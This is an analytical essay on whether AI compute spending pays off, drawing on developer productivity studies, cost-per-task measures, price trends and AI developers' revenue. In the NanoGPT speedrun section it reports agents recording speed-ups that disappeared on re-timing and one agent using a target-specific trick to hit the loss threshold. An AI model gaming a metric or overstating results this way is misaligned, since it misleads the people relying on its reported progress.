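Ten million workers at $50 an hour earn $1 trillion a year, so the best amount to spend on a model that lasts a year is about $27 billion. Twice as many workers would justify spending twice as much. Workers take 6.3% less time with a model trained on ten times the compute, so output per hour grows as compute to the power 0.03, which is a tiny elasticity. METR's time horizon grew as compute to the power 0.45.

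Once everyone who could benefit has the model, savings that grow logarithmically with training compute can't pay for another tenfold increase in compute. Such increases can continue only if better algorithms make them cheaper or the larger model becomes useful for work that the smaller one could not do. Merali's experiments cannot detect such new uses because every participant had a fixed task.

### From written code to released software

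All of this assumes that an hour saved is worth an hour's wage to the employer. That holds if the employer pays for fewer hours, or if workers use the time to produce something of equal value. Workers often seem to do more instead of working less. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 staff, which found that AI made employees more productive but did not reduce their workload. The employer's gain then depends on the value of the additional work.

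Software is a good place to look for these gains because programmers leave a record at every stage of their work. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes to the code. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a set of changes and merge it into the main version. A release is a numbered version for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked these records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

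Demirer and his co-authors studied autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits, but the gain shrank at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing it. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

| Increase after adopting the tool | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
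|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Some of the extra lines are padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would inflate its measured effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, well below the 109% for supervised agents. Some of that 23% may also be a real productivity gain from Docker.

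They explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, so ρ = −3. With σ this far below 1, more code is of little use without more people to review it.

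Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives a factor of 1.54 for files, and repeating it gives 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. If AI could write unlimited code instantly and people still did everything else at the same pace, the formula would give a 9.5% rise in releases, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete.

This model implies that a larger AI model would add almost no releases if it only wrote code faster, but may add many if it could also take over reviewing or testing. Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their lines of code, and Demirer and colleagues think this is because the agents also help at later stages. The model is rough because it has two parameters fitted to five data points and holds human effort fixed at each stage,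 whereas a company can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

The study also offers some evidence that better models bring larger gains. Among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits shrank and levelled off during 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, whose underlying model did not change during the study, saw no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice. They could not tell how much of the models' improvement came from compute.

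Developers put between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use that new apps attracted in their first three months did not grow. The additional apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. App store data also exclude the software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

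### A company that set out to double its output

A company's internal records can show where work accumulates. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

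The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase came from AI, so to isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use.

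Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Heavy users may have had more to deliver anyway. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows over time. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found one as large as those after actual model launches.

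The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

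The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so quality did not collapse. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, would not yet appear in these figures. Automated review also eases a bottleneck, because the company no longer needs a person to review every change. Whether this is a real gain or only postpones problems depends on the quality of the automated reviews, which He and colleagues did not measure.

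Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. In Merali's translation experiment, by contrast, the models' answers for nearly 1,400 tasks cost less than a dollar in total. At $50 an hour, $856 pays for about 17 hours of work, so the cost of running the model is now large enough to matter in the break-even calculation.

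### How long firms take to reorganise

Measured gains are much smaller across whole economies than in most experiments. In *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, Fisher (2025) reports a National Bureau of Economic Research survey that found an average time saving of 2.8%, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. The economist Anders Humlum was surprised that earnings and hours had not yet changed, given how quickly people had taken up AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

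One reply is that new technologies always take time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had bought computers for years, but the machines raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work and trained people in new skills (He et al.). On this view, surveys from 2025 measure AI in organisations that still work as they did before it existed.

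The software studies partly support the reply. At He's company, the effect of adoption grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of it. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI in METR's randomised trial of early 2025, which used mature open-source projects. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's advice that companies make teams smaller and move people to the later stages where work piles up. Most companies had not yet done so.

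The reply can be used to excuse any disappointing result unless it is tied to a testable prediction. The natural prediction is that the gap between code written and software released should narrow at companies that reorganise, but nobody has yet followed enough companies for long enough to check. Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow because each generation of tools has taken over later stages of the work.

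A forecast of affordability depends less on when the gains arrive than on how much of the saved time proves valuable. If the 6.3% saving arrived five years late and the developer paid 10% a year for its capital, the $1 billion model would need about 230,000 workers to break even instead of 143,000. If only a sixth of the saved time became something of value, roughly the ratio of additional releases to additional commits, the model would need about 860,000 workers. The delay is also riskier for a single developer than for the industry, because within five years customers will have moved on to newer models, possibly from a competitor, and will take with them the working habits they built around the old one.

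## The cost of a finished task compared with human work

An agent that works alone for hours and runs its own experiments can cost thousands of dollars, so a customer has to compare its cost with what a person would charge for the same result. This comparison requires a measure that puts performance and spending on one scale.

### Scores, budgets and the human alternative

In a July 2026 note on measures of agent ability, METR starts from two curves. The curve s_A(x) gives the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) gives the score a person reaches for the same money. Spending should include everything the work needs, such as wages, tokens and experiments.

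Most benchmark tables report the score at fixed spending, which is s_A at one chosen budget. This is enough if more money would barely raise the score. If scores keep climbing, the choice of budget may determine which model looks better. Another measure, spending at fixed score, is the smallest budget an agent needs to reach a chosen target. Studies of falling AI prices use this measure, but it is undefined when the agent cannot reach the target at any price.

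METR also defines measures that use the human curve. Human-relative saving is the largest gap between what a person would have cost to reach the agent's score and what the agent cost:

saving = max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

Here s_H⁻¹(s) is the price of getting score s from a person. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

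horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent, and an agent's percentage speed-up is 0.04 times the square root of the dollars it spends.

| Speed-up | Agent's cost | Human cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $100 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 1% | $625 | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| 2% | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 3% | $5,625 | $7,500 | $1,875 |
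| 4% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The expenditure horizon is $10,000, but the agent saves its user only $2,500. The user should stop the agent at 2% and pay a person for any further gains, because beyond that point each extra improvement costs more from the agent than from a person. A forecast in dollars should therefore use the saving rather than the horizon, although METR finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

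The horizon also can't be measured once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. The ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score would still be informative. In the example, this ratio falls from 10 at a 0.4% speed-up to 1 at a 4% speed-up, so a single figure for how much cheaper an agent is can mislead.

### What $10,000 bought on NanoGPT

METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that they had spent about 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up. METR combined these interviews with an AI model's estimates for the other contributions, and estimated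 that each 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the final programs again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many scores can record improvements that don't exist. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 reached about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

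Even the confirmed speed-ups overstate the useful work. The contest's maintainer reviewed the models' changes and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network just before the loss reached the target, a trick too specific to that target. A customer who can use only half of a measured gain pays twice as much per unit of useful improvement as per unit of measured improvement.

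The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up costs $10,000 in labour instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160. The true cost may well be higher than $2,500. One contributor reported about 500 further hours of thinking and discussion over the year, or about 28 more hours for each of their 18 records.

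Experiments made up between 70% and 90% of most agents' costs, and many of them were probably unnecessary. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress flattened early. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, spending more or running the same agent again helps little.

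METR values all human work on the contest at about $250,000, so horizons of a few thousand dollars are small by comparison. But The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The difference between GPT-5, which achieved nothing, and GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models could do considerably better.

### Paying for failed attempts

A speed-up can be large or small, but much paid work is either acceptable or not. For such work, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

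cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average to finish a task, if the attempts are independent. If it never succeeds, the cost of a finished task is infinite. Erol and colleagues also estimate what a qualified expert would charge and assign each problem to the cheapest option, human or model.

One study tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama 3.1 8B cost about $0.00005 per correct answer, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cost about 400 times as much. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, the extra reasoning was worth its cost. The average problem cost $15.33 with a choice between Llama 3.1 8B and a human expert, and $2.03 with a choice between the reasoning model o3-mini and an expert. Asking a model several times and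 taking the majority answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost.

The formula omits the cost of checking whether an answer is right. That cost is negligible for an arithmetic problem, but for a contract or a computer program it can exceed the cost of running the model. Suppose model A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, model B costs $8 and succeeds 80% of the time, and a person spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt.

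| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Model cost per success | $5 | $10 |
| Checking cost per success | $25 | $12.50 |
| Total cost per success | $30 | $22.50 |

Without checking, a finished task costs half as much with A as with B. When each check costs $10, B is a quarter cheaper than A because its users check half as many attempts. The two models break even when a check costs $4, or about five minutes of a worker's time at $50 an hour. With $10 checks, B could cost up to $14 an attempt, seven times as much as A, before A became the better buy. If a person would do the whole job for $25, using B saves $2.50, while using A costs more than paying the person.

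Retrying may not work, however. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others. If A likewise always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the other 60%, a person has to do that 60% however many times A retries. Under GDPval's rule of one attempt followed by human rework, the $25 job costs $27 with A and $23 with B, so B is still the only model that saves money.

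Further gains in accuracy are worth less as long as a person checks every result. Raising B's success rate from 80% to 90% cuts the cost per success by $2.50, to $20, and a 100% success rate would cut it only to $18. The larger saving comes when a model is reliable enough for the customer to check less. If model C costs $12 an attempt, succeeds 99% of the time, and needs a check on only one result in ten, each accepted result costs about $13.

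About 0.9% of C's accepted results would contain an unnoticed mistake. If each missed mistake did more than about $1,050 of damage, B with full checking would be cheaper, assuming its checkers catch everything. The value of the last few percentage points of accuracy therefore depends on what a mistake costs, which a benchmark score doesn't include. Where mistakes do little damage, a small drop in the error rate can make most of the checking unnecessary and justify a much more expensive model.

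### The falling price of a fixed score

Several groups have tracked the spending needed to reach a fixed score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They focused on models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would ignore the rest.

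The price of achieving the same score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On practice papers for the AIME contest, it fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on only 13 observations, and its interval runs from a price rise of nearly half to a 32-fold fall. This is weak evidence about software work, which accounts for many of the largest AI bills.

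Prices can fall because models become cheaper to run or because sellers accept less profit. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Prices for the best-value open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics papers. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. When they included every open model, prices fell more slowly, by 1.2-fold and 2.7-fold a year respectively.

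In a later study, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found a faster decline. They estimated that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that a score of about 81% on the science test cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

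The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, it was falling by 32% a quarter (5-fold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability may charge extra until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. Their method also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that can reach the score, and developers may have trained some of the cheap models specifically for these tests.

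Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by following the whole market instead of its cheapest suppliers. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, then estimated how the price per token changed for a given capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, whereas a 13-fold fall is 92% a year. An index that followed the price of each existing model would have shown a fall of only 7%, because most of the improvement came from new models priced close to the models they surpassed. The whole decline came in 2025, with no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

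A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper task, because a newer model may write many more tokens before it answers. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the result depended on the method and the months covered. In one estimate the price rises by 36% a year from April 2025, in another it more than doubles each year from September 2025, and in a third it falls by 38% a year from March 2026. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes zero change. The token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It had measured each model's token use only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply that figure to earlier months. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that finding.

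Gundlach's and Epoch's studies give better evidence on this point because they count the tokens used on each test. But their tasks are mostly exam questions and puzzles, so the price of a day's office work could be falling much more slowly. All of these studies also leave out private discounts, and some developers may sell below cost to win customers. Zhu warns that in such a market list prices may be far from cost. A price cut paid for by investors helps customers but doesn't show that AI has become cheaper to supply.

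### Ord and Epoch AI on the rising bill

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each of the three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching older scores fell. In their example of how both can happen, the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

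About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending on running the models. At a small fixed budget, progress on that test had nearly stopped, while progress in mathematics and software was similar at every budget.

Toby Ord expects the rising cost of running models to persist. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay for those outputs every time they use a model, whereas they share the cost of training. Ord also estimated, from charts that OpenAI published with o1, that using 100 times as much computation at run time raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that the same gain from reinforcement learning would have taken 10,000 times as much training.

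Ord also calculated what agents cost on METR's tasks for each hour the work would take a human. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at the task length where it was most economical and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. o3 failed half the time at that length, so a finished task cost about $1,050 by the cost-of-pass formula. A person paid $150 an hour would have done it for $225.

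Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities often need long, expensive outputs, but disputes that they stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs instead fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

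Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and a better training method can make the gains from reinforcement learning much steeper. But Epoch AI admits that very small models may never be able to do general agent work, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Prices may therefore fall more slowly for real tasks than for test questions.

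Epoch AI has the better case on how long a given task stays expensive, because Ord's hourly figures are for models at their release. Its reply does not settle whether the newest abilities will keep getting more expensive, since developers move on to harder tasks as the old ones become cheap. Answering that question requires comparing what the AI costs with what a person would cost for the same task.

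Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models attempt tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. If human work costs $150 an hour, an attempt at a two-hour task would cost $9 and an attempt at a 16-hour task would cost $72, so the cost rises in proportion to the human work replaced.

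This is hard to reconcile with Ord's figure for o3. Part of the explanation may be that the models were measured at different levels of spending, since Grok 4's cost per hour varied more than 30-fold in Ord's data. An agent that keeps working after it has stopped making progress will look expensive even if the useful part of its work was cheap.

The 3% figure also excludes the cost of failed attempts and checking. Suppose somebody spends two hours, or $300, checking each attempt at the 16-hour task. With a 50% success rate, each success costs ($72 + $300)/0.5, or $744, which is 31% of the $2,400 a person would charge. Most of that cost is human time, so a more reliable model could reduce it even if the model were more expensive to run.

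### Which price a sustainability forecast needs

How fast AI's price falls determines when customers will start using it for a task it can already do. Suppose a person would charge $10,000 for the task that costs $50,000 with AI. AI would match that price in about eight months if its price fell tenfold a year, and in a year if it fell fivefold. A high initial price delays the use of a new ability, but prevents it only if the price stops falling before it reaches the human price.

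The cost of using the newest ability is more useful for forecasting compute costs, because the purpose of the forecast is to judge whether the next, more expensive model will pay for itself. But rising spending alone doesn't show that returns are poor. According to the business school IMD, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 a month per user. That is $2.5 million to $10 million a month. Whether Uber spent too much depends on the value of the engineers' additional work.

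The forecast should therefore divide the full cost of a finished task, including failures and checking, by what a person would charge to do it. If this ratio stays well below one as tasks get longer, larger bills mean customers are buying more work. If it approaches one on the tasks each new model adds, customers have no reason to pay for the next model unless it is faster or better than a person, or does work they would never have given to a person.

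The falling price of old abilities also limits how long a developer has to earn back a model's training cost. If the price falls 47% a quarter and the developer has to match it, a model that sells the same number of tasks every quarter earns 47% of its lifetime revenue in the first quarter and 72% in the first two. To keep revenue level, the developer would have to sell 1.9 times as many tasks each quarter as in the previous one. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that such a short-lived advantage makes large profits hard to imagine. The cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, Hindustan Times reports, so developers have more to earn back on each new model.

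## Revenue per dollar of compute

Developers earn back the cost of training from what customers pay, and revenue records those payments in dollars. Benchmark scores, task lengths and hours saved all need a conversion first. Dividing revenue by the compute bill gives a simple measure:

revenue per dollar of compute = revenue in a period / spending on compute in the same period

According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026), Anthropic reports this ratio to investors as "compute efficiency". A ratio below 1 means that revenue doesn't cover the cost of compute. A developer with a ratio above 1 can still lose money, because it also pays its staff and the partners who resell its models.

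### Run rate, revenue, margin and profit

News reports about AI companies mix several measures of revenue. The largest is usually the run rate, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a year. OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, but the company booked $13.07 billion of revenue that year. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the lower figure comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified.

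The two figures are compatible. A run rate that climbs from $6 billion to $20 billion at a steady percentage rate over a year yields about $11.6 billion of revenue, because revenue in most months is well below that of the final month. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its revenue for the year was about half that, at $4.6 billion, according to Sacra's investment-research profile *Anthropic*.

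Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Operating profit also subtracts training, research, sales and salaries, and net profit includes gains and losses on the company's financing. These figures can differ widely within a single quarter, as they did in the accounts Anthropic published in autumn 2026 before its initial public offering (IPO).

| Measure | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
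|---|---|
| Revenue scaled up to a year | $67.8 billion |
| Revenue booked | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit |
| Operating result | $0.6 billion loss |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss |

The adjusted result leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Most of the net loss is a $21.9 billion accounting charge on financing such as notes that investors can exchange for shares. The amount Anthropic notionally owed these investors rose with the company's value. The charge involved no cash, so the net loss is useless as evidence about returns to compute. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly figures are also unaudited.

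Reported revenue depends on accounting choices. Futurum warns that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its figures look larger than those of companies that report net. Under gross reporting, a company counts the full price a customer pays through a reseller and records the reseller's cut as an expense.

The compute bill also covers more than serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent about $9 billion on compute. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, while training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic therefore kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents.

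Revenue was thus 6.8 times the cost of serving customers but only 1.8 times the cost of all compute. If all the partner fees and marketing were resellers' commission, reporting revenue net of that commission would lower the second ratio to about 1.5. A compute-cost forecast needs the ratio to all compute, because its purpose is to predict whether customers will pay for the next model as well as for running the current one.

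### What customers gain beyond the price

If a customer would have paid $50 for a piece of work and gets it for $1, the $49 gain, which economists call consumer surplus, does not appear in any company's revenue. In OpenAI's GDPval study, using GPT-5 cost $0.76 per office task and saved $54 after accounting for the cost of checking and redoing work. By that estimate, a customer who paid $0.76 kept about 99% of the benefit.

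The share can be much smaller for heavy users. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 a month per developer, and AI raised output by 46%. For a developer who works 160 hours a month at $50 an hour, the extra output is worth $3,680 if it is as valuable as the rest, and the firm keeps about three-quarters of that. If only a sixth of the extra output is useful, it is worth $613, and the firm loses money.

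Free chatbot use creates consumer surplus but little or no revenue. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, so even a small benefit per user would add up to a large total. If each user gained one dollar a week, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $52 billion a year, four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Revenue is therefore a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. It is a better measure of what a private developer can afford, because the developer can't pay for chips with benefits that its customers keep.

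### OpenAI's revenue grew in step with its capacity

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in January 2026 by OpenAI's finance chief, compares the company's compute and revenue over three years. It measures compute by the electrical capacity of the company's data centres in gigawatts (GW). All the figures are company claims, and the revenue is annualised.

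| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The ratio stayed level, apart from a small rise in 2025 that rounding could explain. Revenue grew about as fast as capacity, an elasticity of roughly 1. That return is far better than the return on any technical measure for a single training run.

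However, gigawatts measure electrical power rather than dollars or FLOP, and newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that arithmetic per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year. If arithmetic per watt improved at the same rate, OpenAI's revenue per FLOP fell by about half between 2023 and 2025.

The only year with reported accounts, 2025, looks much worse in dollars. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and had $13 billion of revenue, according to the Financial Times, cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If those payments were all for compute and OpenAI had no other supplier, it earned a little under 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so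 this is a rough estimate.

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* presents the link as the company's claim. Three data points can't establish it, and the figures would look the same even if better models had no commercial value, because a developer that sold one unchanged model to ten times as many customers would need about ten times the computing capacity to serve them and would earn ten times the revenue. The ratio of total revenue to total compute shows that OpenAI found buyers for its capacity. Friar's figures don't separate training from serving, so they can't show what larger training runs add.

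### Anthropic's ratio rose fivefold and then fell

Anthropic's accounts allow the calculation in dollars. The table combines figures from Sacra, Tully and Tom's Hardware with second-quarter revenue for 2025 from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. Some entries are sums or differences of published figures, so their last digit may be wrong. The last column is the rise in revenue since the previous quarter divided by the rise in compute spending.

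| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | about 6 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 1.3 |

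Revenue per dollar of compute rose 2.6-fold, from 0.67 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. The marginal return peaked in the first quarter of 2026, one quarter before the average return.

In the third quarter of 2026, each added dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of added revenue, well below the average of $1.72 per dollar. Revenue rose 47% and compute spending 78%, an elasticity of about 0.67. Over the year to that quarter, the elasticity was about 1.6, so returns appear to be increasing when measured over the year but diminishing when measured over the latest quarter.

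The ratio fell partly because compute cost more. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It has not published the difference. If the second quarter included no short-term compute, a premium of about 52% would explain the whole fall.

The second quarter may also have been unusually good. The newsletter Analytics Drift points out that in May and June SpaceX charged Anthropic less than its full rate of $1.25 billion a month. Even if Anthropic had paid nothing for those two months, adding the full rate to its compute costs would lower the ratio only to about 1.4, and the real discount was presumably smaller.

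Timing also distorts the ratio. Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. When demand jumps, the ratio rises because revenue grows while earlier orders have already fixed the compute bill. The ratio falls when new data centres open before customers arrive. Research spending in one quarter also pays for models that earn money in later ones, which makes a fast-growing developer's current models look less profitable than they are.

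Compute made up $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The company earned $1.77 in revenue per dollar of compute and would have needed $1.83 to break even with its costs unchanged.

### OpenAI's argument, link by link

Friar argues that value keeps pace with cost because compute leads to better models, better models to wider use, wider use to revenue, and revenue to more compute. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing. If every link held, step 3 of the compute-cost argument (that buyers' payments rise more slowly than cost) would be false.

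Compute does improve models, though with diminishing returns: roughly ten points on Epoch AI's index for ten times the training compute.

The evidence that better models bring more use is less clear. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew about 13-fold. If the retention figure covers all customers, existing customers account for roughly 70% of the latest revenue.

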